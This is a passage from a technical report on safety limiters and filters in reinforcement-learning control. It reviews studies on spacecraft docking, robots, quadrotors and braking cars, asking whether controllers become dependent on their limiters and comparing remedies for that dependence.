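A better comparison is between controllers trained with and without the limiter, all tested with it off. Hamilton and colleagues trained a separate batch of ordinary controllers for each of the four limiters. In two dimensions, these batches docked in 47, 37, 27 and 20 per cent of episodes, an average of 33 per cent. The controllers trained with the limiter and no penalty docked in 34 per cent. Training with this limiter therefore left them no worse at docking than ordinary training did. Neither group's reward included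 the speed limit, so neither was directly trained to obey it.

The repeated batches also show how much luck affects the results. Ordinary training with a penalty doesn't involve the limiter either, so its four batches should be repeats of one another, but their success rates in two dimensions ranged from 68 to 93 per cent. The 12-point difference between the penalised and unpenalised controllers in the table (46 against 34 per cent) is about half that 25-point spread, so it could be luck. The drop from 92 to 34 per cent when the limiter is switched off is much harder to put down to luck, because it compares the same controllers.

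The study attributes the large spread in its results to the seeds, with some controllers becoming dependent on the limiter and others not. That may be right, but the published spread in success is not evidence for it. For a success rate $p$, the figure after the ± sign is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the standard deviation across single episodes that either succeed or fail. A success rate of 46 per cent gives 0.50 whether every controller docks about half the time or about half the controllers always dock and the rest never do.

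### Was the penalty too small?

The sizes of the rewards and penalties may explain why the intervention penalty worked in three dimensions but failed in two. A successful docking earned 1 point, and each intervention subtracted 0.001. Each step above the speed limit subtracted at least 0.1, a hundred times as much. In two dimensions, the limiter intervened about 108 times per episode with the penalised controllers, so they lost only about 0.11 points by flying fast and letting the limiter brake.

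In three dimensions, the limiter apparently did not keep controllers under the speed limit. Unpenalised controllers had an average return of −33 even with the limiter on. A crash, a thousand interventions and drifting out of bounds would together subtract little more than 3 points, so nearly all of the loss must come from the speeding penalty, which the tests always counted. With a limiter that let it speed, a penalised controller would incur this larger penalty in training and learn to slow down.

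The same pattern appears with the other switching limiter. Controllers trained with it but without a penalty had returns of −23 and −24 while it was on, so it also let violations through. Controllers trained with a penalty broke the limit on only about one step per episode when it was off. This is an inference from published averages. Hamilton and colleagues assume that no violations can occur while a limiter is running, and they left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

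They recommend ordinary training with a penalty for violations if unsafe exploration is allowed, and the limiter with a penalty if training has to be safe. The first option suits a simulator, where breaking the speed limit does no harm, but not learning on a spacecraft in orbit. Its success rates varied, but in all eight docking batches trained with PPO, the controllers averaged only 0.9 to 1.3 violating steps per episode without a limiter. With SAC, most batches averaged about 10 to 30.

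### Backup switching and barrier filtering

Hamilton and colleagues found that the limiter that combined a formula with backup switching was best for training. Their explanation is that a switching limiter intervenes only at the last moment, so the controller gathers more varied experience, while a barrier filter intervenes earlier and produces more duplicated data.

One of their own comparisons supports the first half of this. Penalised ordinary controllers were nearly safe by themselves, with about one violating step per episode in two dimensions. The switching limiter intervened on about one step per flight, but the barrier filter with the same kind of safe set intervened on 135, restricting behaviour that didn't need it.

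The final results are less tidy. The table below compares PPO controllers trained with a penalty for interventions.

| Limiter | 2D, on | 2D, off | 2D violations | 3D, on | 3D, off | 3D violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, switching | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| Simulation, switching | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| Formula, barrier filter | 0.93 | 0.80 | 153 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 6.0 |
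| Simulation, barrier filter | 0.95 | 0.77 | 156 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 78 |

Late intervention doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because then controllers trained with either switching limiter should do better than those trained with either barrier filter. In two dimensions, controllers trained with either barrier filter docked far more often without the limiter than those trained using simulation with switching. All three groups broke the speed limit about equally often.

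The worst result, in the bottom right of the table, is weak evidence about learning because that barrier filter was too restrictive for the task. In three dimensions it intervened on every step, and switching it on for controllers trained *without* it cut their success from 80 to 3 per cent. The study also didn't measure how varied the training data were, so the second half of the explanation remains untested. The leaky limiters suggest another explanation for why the switching ones did well.

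### Removing the limiter in an ablation

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained controllers that choose both an action and how long to hold it. Longer intervals reduce sensing and communication and earn a higher reward. The limiter predicts the next state and, if that state looks unsafe, switches to a standard feedback controller at the shortest interval.

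When Haroon and colleagues disabled the limiter and its penalty, the average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart with a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor moving in a plane. The cart and the quadrotor also strayed further from their targets. They call the limiter essential based on this evidence. However, they appear to have compared separately trained controllers, with three seeds each, so the comparison measures what the limiter adds to training. It doesn't show how a controller trained with the limiter would perform if the limiter were then removed, and it can't separate the effect of the override from that of the penalty.

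The intervention rates are more informative about dependence. The SAC controllers triggered almost no interventions in normal conditions. An episode with no interventions would have gone the same way without the limiter, so these controllers did not depend on it while conditions stayed normal. The value-based algorithm, DQN, had intervention rates of 0.4, 0.04 and 2 per cent at its best checkpoints on the three machines. Its penalty was 100 points per intervention, while the ordinary reward for a step was at most 10 points on the pendulum and 18 on the other two machines. This penalty was a far stronger deterrent than the one in the docking tasks.

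The controllers' dependence on the limiter became clear when the machine was lighter than in training. With a pendulum 30 per cent lighter, the DQN controller's intervention rate rose to 30 per cent, and on the lighter cart-pole the rate reached 14 per cent. Every episode still finished safely. An on/off test at the normal mass would have shown almost no dependence in either controller.

Another of their experiments produced almost exactly what TR 5469 warns about. They fixed the pendulum's interval at 0.40 seconds and let the network learn only the action. The limiter took over on 81 per cent of steps, so the system in effect became the backup controller at its shortest interval, whatever the network had learned. The network had no safe way to work at such long intervals, even though the limits weren't crude.

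Haroon and colleagues also got poor results from PPO, the algorithm that Hamilton and colleagues found to benefit most from a limiter. On the pendulum, PPO either settled on the shortest interval or kept triggering the limiter, with intervention rates of 45 to 80 per cent. The tasks and penalties differ too much between the two studies to conclude which kind of algorithm is better.

### Robot teams, humanoids and copied demonstrations

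The most severe case of dependence comes from simulated robot teams. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained robots to reach their goals among obstacles and one another. A SAC policy trained behind a barrier filter collided in 98 per cent of episodes once they removed the filter. They give two causes. The filter hides the consequences of unsafe proposals, so the critic overvalues them (the action aliasing described earlier). It also keeps near-collisions out of the training data, so the policy never learns how to respond to them.

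Dependence is not inevitable, though. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, argue that a policy trained only behind a filter "may never internalize the constraint". They trained with both the filter and a reward for respecting the barrier. They report that a Unitree G1 humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without the filter.

Gadipudi and colleagues tried the same method on their robots, with 300 test episodes in each setting. A single robot collided in at most 4 per cent of episodes. With three robots and two obstacles, there were collisions in 3 to 6 per cent of episodes when the robots could set their velocity directly, and in 23 to 24 per cent when they could set only their acceleration. With four obstacles and control of acceleration, there were collisions in 44 to 67 per cent. Momentum and crowding seem to increase dependence on the limiter.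 Gadipudi and colleagues developed a competing method, but their test shows that a reward for safety does not always remove dependence.

A controller trained without a limiter can instead perform worse when one is added. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested robot policies trained on human demonstrations. The policies succeeded about 80 per cent of the time both without a limiter and with one that slows the robot down but keeps it on its planned path. A barrier filter often pushed the robot off that path into states missing from the demonstrations, and the policy had difficulty recovering. In simulation, the success rate was 51 per cent higher with the path-keeping limiter than with the barrier filter. A controller may therefore do better with a limiter on or off, depending on which condition is closer to its training.

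### Measuring whether a controller copies its limiter

An on/off test barely detects copying, as explained earlier, but the size of the limiter's corrections gives a hint. In two-dimensional docking, each of the two thrust components could range from −1 to 1, so any two actions could differ by at most 2.83. With simulation and switching, the limiter moved the unpenalised controllers' actions by 2.2 on average when it intervened. Corrections this large suggest pushing, because a controller that copied the limiter would need only small ones.

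With PPO, training on executed actions discouraged controllers from copying the limiter, although it ought to do the opposite. Behind the limiter that uses a formula and switching, the average correction was 12.8, which means the proposed actions were far outside the thrusters' range. The same limiter intervened so rarely on the penalised controllers that little can be inferred from its corrections. Hamilton and colleagues did not compare the network's output with the limiter's near the edge of the safe set, or retrain the controllers with a tighter limit to see whether their behaviour would follow it.

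Gadipudi and colleagues did measure copying, because they wanted it. Besides training on executed actions, they generated artificial near-collisions, asked the filter for a safe action in each, and trained the policy to match it. Their measure of error is the distance between the policy's action and the filter's. They prove that a close enough copy stays nearly safe. Let $h$ be the distance to the edge of the safe set, and let the filter allow the robot to lose that distance at a rate of at most $\kappa h$. If the copy never exceeds the allowed rate by more than $\nu$, then for robots that set their velocity directly and start in the safe set,

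$$h\ge-\frac{\nu}{\kappa}$$

at all times. With $\kappa=2$ per second and an error of 0.1 m/s, the robot can cross the edge by at most 5 centimetres, so a 10-centimetre margin around each obstacle would be enough. The errors do not add up over time, because the rule becomes stricter the further the robot goes past the edge. The bound requires the error to stay small in every state the robot visits, which a low average training error doesn't ensure.

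These policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a filter when they could observe only nearby robots and obstacles. Each of the six settings had 300 episodes, so by the rule from the opening section its collision rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. When the policies could observe the whole scene, they collided in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes with three robots and four obstacles.

The filter starts from the actions of a hand-written reference controller that heads for the goal, so a policy that only copied the filter's output would drive like that controller behind a filter. Any improvement has to come from the reward, so the method trains on both the reward and the filter's output.

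### Does dependence matter?

Some designers do not consider dependence a fault. The optimality proof by Oh and colleagues assumes that the same limiter stays on in service. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for competitive games, likewise calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* also deploys the policy and filter together. On this view, a policy's poor results without the filter are not evidence of how the deployed system will perform.

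The argument is sound within its limits, but there are practical reasons to remove a limiter. For a team of 20 robots, the joint filter in the study by Gadipudi and colleagues needs every robot's state and proposed action, and takes 16.9 milliseconds to compute, a third of the time available. The policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needs no communication. Yang and colleagues cite humanoid robots' limited computing power and noisy sensors. If the limiter is meant only to make training safe, a controller that collides in 98 per cent of episodes without it is a failure.

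A limiter that is meant to stay on can still fail. Suppose it is off for the whole of one episode in a thousand. With the 98 per cent policy, these failures cause about one collision per thousand episodes. With a policy that collides in 1 per cent of episodes by itself, they cause about one per hundred thousand. A designer who relies on the first policy has to make the limiter about a hundred times more dependable to get the same collision rate.

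Limiter failures are often less obvious than a shutdown. The limiter may keep running with a wrong estimate of the machine's mass or the distance to an obstacle, and a controller that has learned to fly or drive at the limit will then be at the wrong limit. Haroon and colleagues came closest to testing this when they used lighter machines without updating the limiter's model. The limiter still prevented failures, but they never made the errors large enough for it to fail.

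This matters most when engineers count the controller as a second line of defence. An on/off test is then a sensible minimum, because a controller that fails it can't serve as a backup. Passing is not enough, since a controller that had learned to copy the limiter exactly would also pass but make the same mistakes. To check for shared mistakes, engineers would have to feed the limiter wrong information in simulation and see whether the controller still keeps the machine safe.

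## How can a controller be trained within limits without leaning on them?

In the on/off tests, a controller's dependence on the limiter varied greatly with its training method. The simplest way to reduce this dependence is to change only the reward and keep the same limiter and learning algorithm.

### Penalising the correction

Behind a projecting limiter, the braking car at 75 metres and 28 m/s gets the same reward for every proposal from −1.79 to +3 m/s² (action aliasing). A penalty on the size of the correction separates these proposals again. If $a$ is the proposed action and $\tilde a$ the executed one, the learner receives

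$$r'=r-w\,\|a-\tilde a\|^2$$

where the weight $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. A proposal of +3 needs a correction of 4.79 m/s² and costs $22.9w$. A proposal of 0 costs $3.2w$, and −1.79 costs nothing. The car brakes at 1.79 m/s² in all three cases, but the critic can now learn a slope that points back towards the safe set. At +3, the immediate penalty falls by about $9.6w$ for each m/s² by which the network lowers its proposal.

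A fixed penalty per intervention, which Hamilton and colleagues used in their docking tasks, provides no such slope, because the penalty is the same for +3 and −1.7. It only separates safe proposals from unsafe ones, so the learner has to find the edge of the safe set by chance.

Because the critic also adds up future penalties, a controller can learn to avoid states where the limiter would correct it later, for instance by slowing down before it nears the obstacle.

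In theory, the penalty for proposing actions beyond the limit does not change which policy is best. With a perfect limiter, the best safe policy can propose only actions that the limiter passes unchanged. It then incurs no penalty, and a penalty cannot raise any other policy's score above its own. In practice, a learner explores with random proposals and is penalized for those beyond the limit, so it learns to keep its proposals away from the limit.

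Suppose the car earns one point for each m/s² of braking it avoids, and the network draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The table shows, for each weight, the mean proposal that earns the most points, ignoring the brakes' own limit of −6 m/s².

| Weight $w$ | Best mean proposal (m/s²) | Unsafe proposals | Average executed action (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
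| 0.1 | −0.93 | 81% | −1.90 |
| 1 | −2.02 | 41% | −2.31 |
| 10 | −3.09 | 10% | −3.14 |
| 100 | −3.99 | 1.4% | −3.99 |

With a weight of 0.1, the network still relies on the limiter for four out of five proposals. Raising the weight to 100 nearly eliminates this reliance, but the network then brakes more than twice as hard as safety requires. The excess braking comes from the randomness in its proposals. If their standard deviation shrinks to 0.1 m/s² during training, the best mean for a weight of 100 is −1.92 m/s², very close to the limit.

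### Filtering, penalties and safe starts on a quadrotor

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig combined the penalty with two other changes to training. They passed every training action through a predictive safety filter, and they started episodes only from states in which the filter could find a safe plan. Safe starts matter because a state can satisfy all the limits and still make a later violation unavoidable, as with our car at 75 metres and 31 m/s.

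Their simulated Crazyflie quadrotor had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The path extended slightly beyond the permitted positions, so the reward for following it encouraged the drone to cross the limit. The highest possible return was 250. They trained PPO controllers with five random seeds and tested each from 100 safe starting states.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Rate of change of commands | Training steps outside the limits |
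|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, $w=0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, $w=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, $w=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, $w=100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Controllers trained with a weight of $w=1$ had the best return with the filter on but performed very poorly without it. Raising the weight to 10 removed this dependence on average and reduced the return by 1.6 per cent. But the filter-off average for $w=10$ has a standard deviation of 50, so some flights still went badly. At $w=100$ the return fell further, as expected from an overly conservative controller.

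The returns measure only how closely the drone followed the path, so a high return with the filter off does not mean that it flew safely. All the controllers stayed within the limits with the filter on and broke them with it off, although higher penalties reduced the number of violations. The few violations during training occurred because the researchers had softened the filter's constraints so that it could always find a solution.

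Filtering prevented nearly all the training violations, and safe starts made learning faster and raised the final return. Penalising corrections gave smoother commands and a higher return at $w=1$. Combining all three gave the best return. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the controllers needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200.

An ordinary penalty for violations achieved much of the gain in return without a filter. At 0.1 per violation, it brought the return to 210.3, less than four points below the best filtered result, and both results had standard deviations of about 14. The filter's clearest advantage was safety during training, which matters most when the controller learns on a real machine.

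The researchers then trained controllers in a more detailed simulation and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie with the filter on. The best possible return was 375. Training with all three changes and $w=1$ gave a return of 316.1, compared with 263.5 for ordinary training and 311.7 for ordinary training with a penalty of 1 per violation. Training with the filter therefore clearly beat ordinary training, but its advantage over a simple violation penalty was small and came with rougher control. The commands of the controller trained with the filter changed about 39 per cent faster than those of the penalised one. With $w=10$ they were almost as smooth as the penalised controller's, but the return fell to 305.5. These flights did not test whether the controllers depended on the filter, because it stayed on.

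### Training through the limiter with an added loss

When the limiter is the last layer of a deterministic policy, its slope is zero in the direction of the correction, and a reward penalty doesn't change that. The designer has to give the network a training signal that bypasses the limiter.

One way is to add the squared correction directly to the loss that training minimises. For our car at +3, the ordinary update is zero, but the added loss pulls the proposal towards −1.79. Once the proposal is safe, the added loss is zero, so it can bring a proposal to the edge of the safe set but never further inside. It also doesn't account for corrections the limiter will have to make later.

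Markgraf and colleagues proposed a second critic to remove both restrictions. This penalty critic, $Q^{\text{pen}}$, learns the discounted sum of present and future penalties for each *proposed* action, while the ordinary critic evaluates executed actions. The update to the actor becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\tilde a\,\nabla_{\tilde a}Q(s,\tilde a)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q^{\text{pen}}(s,a)\big]$$

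The limiter can cancel the first term but not the second. The second term includes future penalties, so it can also move a proposed action from the edge of the allowed range into its interior.

They compared these remedies with the plain reward penalty on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, holding a quadrotor steady, steering a point around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives average returns for TD3, which uses a deterministic policy. For each remedy, it shows the result at the best of four weights from 0.1 to 2.

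| Task | Limiter in environment | Same, with reward penalty | Limiter in policy | Same, with added loss | Same, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the limiter in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and some training runs failed to converge. Both remedies improved it on every task. In statistical tests, the better of the two always matched or beat the reward penalty with the limiter in the environment. The added loss did best on the navigation task, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary. On the other three tasks, where staying well inside the boundary is more useful, the penalty critic did better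 than the added loss, although the plain reward penalty had the best return on the quadrotor. The results somewhat overstate the benefit of all the remedies, because their weights were chosen as the best of four after the tests, while the versions without a remedy had only one attempt.

The reward penalty made some controllers clearly timid, so they relied less on the limiter but performed the task worse. With a weight of 2 on the pendulum, the limiter never intervened in the tests, but the return fell from −11.5 to −45.5. In the building, a weight of 1 also eliminated all interventions and lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1.

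On the navigation task, a large penalty did not make the controller lean less on its limits. With A2C, which uses a stochastic policy, a penalty weight of 1 raised the average number of interventions from 57 to 100 and lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty to weighing safety against the task.

A higher return did not always mean that the controller relied less on the limiter. On the quadrotor, the added loss raised the return by 17 points, but the limiter still intervened about 193 times on average, compared with 200 without the loss. It intervened 135 times with the penalty critic and only 46 times with the plain reward penalty. For a controller that may have to work without its limiter, the reward penalty looks like the better choice on this task, although the study tested the controllers only with the limiter on.

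The two placements also differ in training time. Calculating gradients through the limiter made training 3.6 to 12.5 times slower, depending on how hard the projection was to solve, while the reward penalty added no time. For A2C, a reward penalty and a penalty critic have the same effect, so there is no reason to use the slower method.

### The cage as a teacher on the highway

A network can also learn from the actions a limiter supplies. In their 2019 highway experiments, Kuutti and colleagues trained two networks on the same two hours of driving. The larger one drove for ten simulated hours without a collision or an intervention by the cage. The smaller one, which had a single layer of ten neurons, coped with ordinary traffic, but when the car in front braked hard, it started to slow down and then accelerated into that car. It crashed six times in ten hours without the cage. When the cage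 was active, there were no collisions, and the cage overrode 360 control actions, a total of 14.4 seconds.

They then added these interventions to the training data, with the cage's braking value as the label, and trained the small network for another 100,000 steps. The procedure resembles DAgger, but the cage provides the labels automatically, which avoids the laborious work of having a human driver do it. However, the cage can only label states in which the network was about to do something dangerous.

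In another ten hours of driving, interventions fell from 360 to 198, and the shortest headway rose from 0.78 to 1.15 seconds. Since the car in front braked hard only about once an hour, each figure comes from roughly ten emergencies, and part of the improvement may be due to chance. Kuutti and colleagues did not run the retrained network without the cage, so it is unclear whether it could drive safely alone.

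In the 2021 study, Kuutti and colleagues moved the cage into reinforcement learning. They let it override unsafe actions during training and penalised the network each time, so the network wasted less time on dangerous actions and the states they lead to. They then tested all the trained networks without the cage, in ordinary and adversarial traffic, and report that those trained with it drove more safely. A small network that could not learn to drive by reinforcement learning alone learned to drive without collisions when trained with the cage.

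The network learned different things from the cage in the two studies. The 2019 study treated the cage's output as the correct answer, so training deliberately encouraged the network to copy it. In the 2021 study, a penalty marked the network's proposal as wrong, but the network had to find a better one itself.

Copying the limiter helps when its action is better than what the network would have done, as it was for the small network in an emergency. It also helps when the limiter is too slow to run on the machine's computer, or when the network must eventually work alone. But the cage's braking value is the least braking that its rule accepts, which may be far from the best way to drive. At a headway of 0.9 seconds, the network learns from the cage to brake at 0.6, but not to leave a longer gap beforehand, as a better driver would have done.

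Copying the cage also makes the network a poorer second layer of protection, because it learns the cage's mistakes, such as ignoring road friction. If the designer wants the network and the cage to fail independently, the limiter that labels the training data should differ from the one that protects the machine in service, preferably in its sensors as well as its rule.

### Alternating imitation with projected actions

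Imitation learning can include a limiter's corrections without taking all its answers from the limiter. The obvious way is to add a weighted safety penalty to the imitation loss, but the two parts then pull against each other. Suppose a driver holds their speed at 75 metres and 28 m/s, so that imitation pulls the network's output towards 0 while the penalty pulls it towards −1.79. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the loss is

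$$\tfrac12a^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a+1.79)^2,\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad a=-\frac{1.79\,\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The output settles at −0.90 for a weight of 1, −1.63 for 10 and −1.77 for 100. It is always slightly unsafe, and very large weights require smaller training steps.

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, take the two pulls in turn:

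1. The network takes one ordinary imitation step towards the teacher's actions.
2. The limiter projects the network's new outputs onto the safe sets, without executing them.
3. The network takes several steps towards these projected actions. In the better version of the method, the limiter recalculates them before every step.

If the imitation step moves the car's output a tenth of the way from −1.79 to 0 m/s², and each safety step halves the remaining excess, seven safety steps bring the output back to within 0.002 m/s² of the limit. Training needs no weight to balance imitation against safety, but the safety steps still need to be large enough.

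A real network cannot adjust its action in each state separately, because the same weights produce all its outputs. A correction in one state may spoil the action in another, and the network may be unable to produce all the projected actions at once. Recalculating the targets helps because the network then only has to move its outputs into the safe sets, without hitting particular points on their edges. Cao and Borrelli prove that this version approaches safe actions in all the training states if each step moves the outputs consistently towards the safe sets. The proof does not cover states outside the training data.

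They tested the method on a simulated racing car. The teacher was a planning controller, which was fast but left the permitted region in 31 of 120 episodes. They trained the networks with DAgger, then let them drive without a limiter.

| Training | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of the teacher behind a limiter | 6.7% | 5.189 |
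| Weighted penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Alternating, projected actions held fixed | 6.1% | 5.142 |
| Alternating, projected actions recalculated | 1.0% | 5.139 |

The second row shows that safe examples alone did not produce a safe policy. Alternating reduced violations to 1.0 per cent without slowing the car down, and four of its six training runs had no violations. The 1.0 per cent result depends on a large enough safety weight, which in this method scales the size of the safety steps. With weights of 1 or less, about 13 per cent of episodes contained a violation.

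The method worked, but not for the reason given in the proof. Only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the states in the safety steps needed a correction, and 88 to 95 per cent of the change in the network's outputs fell on states that needed none. To find out what had helped, Cao and Borrelli trained a new network by plain imitation on the data from a finished alternating run. It violated the limits in 3.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 31 per cent for a network trained on the data from a plain run. The safety steps had apparently led the car into states where the teacher's own actions were safer.

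This is encouraging for independence from the limiter, because the new network learned from the teacher's actions in well-chosen states and did not have to copy the limiter's. The evidence comes from one simulated track, and the data experiment used a version of the method with a fixed number of safety steps. Cao and Borrelli still recommend keeping a limiter as a fallback when the controller is in service.

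### Building the constraint into the network

The remaining approach is to design a network that cannot propose certain unsafe actions. A squashing function on the output is enough to enforce fixed bounds, but fixed bounds have the same weakness as a clamp. Masking handles bounds that change with the state, but it has to calculate the safe action set at every step. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) avoids this calculation at run time by controlling the shape of the network's policy near the limit.

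One method places a buffer in front of the unsafe region and requires the network to push the machine away from the limit everywhere in that buffer. Checking an ordinary network at every point is impossible. However, a network built from common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, divides its input space into regions, and within each region its output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. The method adds an adjustment to each layer so that the whole buffer lies in a single region. The designer then only has to check the buffer's corners.

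Suppose our car must not exceed 30 m/s, and the buffer covers speeds from 28 to 30 m/s at distances from 0 to 200 metres. The car cannot pass 30 m/s if the acceleration is zero or negative throughout the buffer. Say the network's outputs at the four corners are −2.1, −2.5, −0.1 and −0.5 m/s². The network is affine on this rectangle, so its highest and lowest outputs are at corners, and every output in the buffer lies between −2.5 and −0.1 m/s². The speed limit therefore holds without a limiter, and the network's output is unrestricted below 28 m/s.

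If a machine's behaviour is not affine, the push has to be strong enough to make up for the difference between that behaviour and an affine approximation. The designer can estimate this difference from a simulator without knowing the machine's equations. Bouvier and colleagues report that in simulations with a seven-joint robot arm, their method satisfied the constraint better and earned more reward than the alternatives they tested.

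The guarantee covers only one linear limit on the state, in a machine that behaves exactly like the simulator and has no random disturbances. It also holds only after training has converged, so the machine may be unsafe until then.

Most importantly, the action must affect the limited quantity directly. The method can enforce a speed limit because acceleration changes speed directly, but it cannot keep the car from hitting the obstacle because acceleration changes distance only through speed. A car at 29 m/s with 40 metres left would satisfy the speed limit and still crash. For this report's central braking problem, the car would still need a limiter that accounts for stopping distance.

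### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Remedy | What it needs | Main side effect | Effect on mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on corrections | A limiter in training and a search for the weight | Timidity if the weight is too large | Reduces pushing against the limit |
| Added loss or penalty critic | A limiter that training can differentiate through | Slower training, and interventions may stay frequent | Reduces pushing |
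| Cage's actions as labels | Recorded interventions | Shared mistakes | Reduces pushing but encourages copying |
| Alternating imitation and projection | A teacher and a projection for each training state | More computation in training | Reduces pushing, with some risk of copying |
| Constraint built into the network | A limit that the action affects directly | A fixed buffer that may be too wide | Prevents pushing for that limit |

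None of these remedies helps when the limiter leaves no choice. Only a less restrictive limiter can change that.

A correction penalty leaves the network free to find its own way of staying safe, but the network can still learn the limiter's mistakes, because the limiter determines which actions are penalised. If the limiter assumes a dry road, the network is not penalised for braking too late on a wet one. A designer could address this in simulation by giving the limiter the wrong road friction in some episodes and penalising collisions directly. The network could then reduce its penalties by using its camera to recognise wet roads, which the limiter cannot do.

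## How well do safety cages hold on real machines?

Most of the results so far come from simulations in which the limiter's model of the machine was correct or nearly so. Real machines have worn brakes, delayed signals and inaccurate distance sensors. Brunke and colleagues point out that safety guarantees depend entirely on the assumptions built into the problem. In their review, for example, they assume that the controller can measure the machine's state with some noise, and they do not cover how to estimate that state from sensor data.

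### How a guarantee fails

At 75 metres and 26 m/s, a perfect limiter for the braking car allows accelerations up to +2.42 m/s². Suppose the network proposes exactly this, but one of the limiter's assumptions is wrong. The table shows how fast the car hits the obstacle if the limiter ignores the error, and the highest acceleration the limiter could safely allow if the designer had planned for the error.

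| Error | Impact speed if ignored | Highest safe acceleration with a margin (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | stops at the obstacle | 2.42 |
| Sensor reads 5 m too far | 7.7 m/s | 0.29 |
| Car responds 0.2 s late | 7.9 m/s | 0.20 |
| Brakes reach only 5.5 m/s² | 7.9 m/s | 0.22 |
| All three | 13.2 m/s | −4.03 |

(In the case of the delay, the car holds its speed until the command takes effect.)

The car can hold its speed with any one of these margins, but with all three it has to brake at 4 m/s², even when nothing is wrong.

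Designers usually guard against a wrong state estimate by subtracting the largest likely error from the measured distance. This works only if the error has a known bound. A camera may miss the obstacle entirely, and no margin covers that. Designers can add a different kind of sensor, such as radar, and make the limiter use the shorter of the two distances, but then the car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle that isn't there.

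The limiter can compensate for delay by predicting where the machine will be when the command takes effect and checking the action from there. At 26 m/s, the car travels 5.2 metres during the 0.2-second delay, so the delay has about as large an effect as the sensor error, and that effect grows with speed.

If the model of the machine may be wrong, the designer can plan for the worst case, as with the weaker brakes in the table or the tube around a predictive filter's planned path. Adaptive control can block fewer actions because it estimates the machine's properties while the machine runs. But Brunke and colleagues note that it requires knowing the form of the uncertainty, tends to overfit to the latest observations, and generally isn't guaranteed to find the true values. For example, a limiter that has adapted to an hour of dry road may allow unsafe actions when the car first reaches ice.

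Disturbances can also exceed the bound the designer assumed. An allowance of 0.5 m/s² covers a downhill gradient of about 5 per cent. On a gradient of 10 per cent, a car driving at the limit would still hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s. Doubling the allowance would prevent this, but the limiter would then require braking of 2.1 m/s² at 26 m/s, even on level roads. Alternatively, the limiter can compare the car's measured motion with its prediction and tighten the limits only when the two differ by more than the bound. This restricts the car less, but it works only if the difference appears before the car needs its full braking power.

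Two limits that are safe separately can also conflict. Suppose a lorry is following so closely that the car must not brake harder than 3 m/s². At 75 metres from an obstacle and 28 m/s, accelerations from −3 to −1.79 m/s² satisfy both limits. Half a second later, no action does, because even if the car has braked at 3 m/s², it now has to brake at 4.65 m/s² or more to avoid the obstacle. The designer can prevent this by computing one invariant safe set for both limits, which lowers the highest speed at 75 metres from 30 to 21.2 m/s. The designer can instead rank the limits and let the limiter break the less important one, which permits more actions but gives up one of the guarantees.

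Finally, the backup controller may fail. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, build a limiter for aircraft whose proof assumes that the backup manoeuvre can keep the aircraft in a small safe set indefinitely. The equivalent assumption for the car is that the brakes work. If one of two brake circuits fails and halves the braking, a car that starts to brake at 30 m/s, 75 metres from the obstacle, hits it at 21.2 m/s. A designer can allow for this by basing the safe set on the braking that remains after a single fault. This lowers the highest permitted speed, also to 21.2 m/s, on every journey, even if the fault never happens.

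### NASA's F-15 and its floating limiter

NASA's F-15 experiments are an unusually well-documented case of limiting a network that learns in flight. Small neural networks added corrections to a conventional controller's pitch, roll and yaw commands to help the aircraft cope with damage. The networks ran on a single processor with no redundancy. The engineers worried most about a hardover, an erroneous command that quickly moves a control surface and holds it there.

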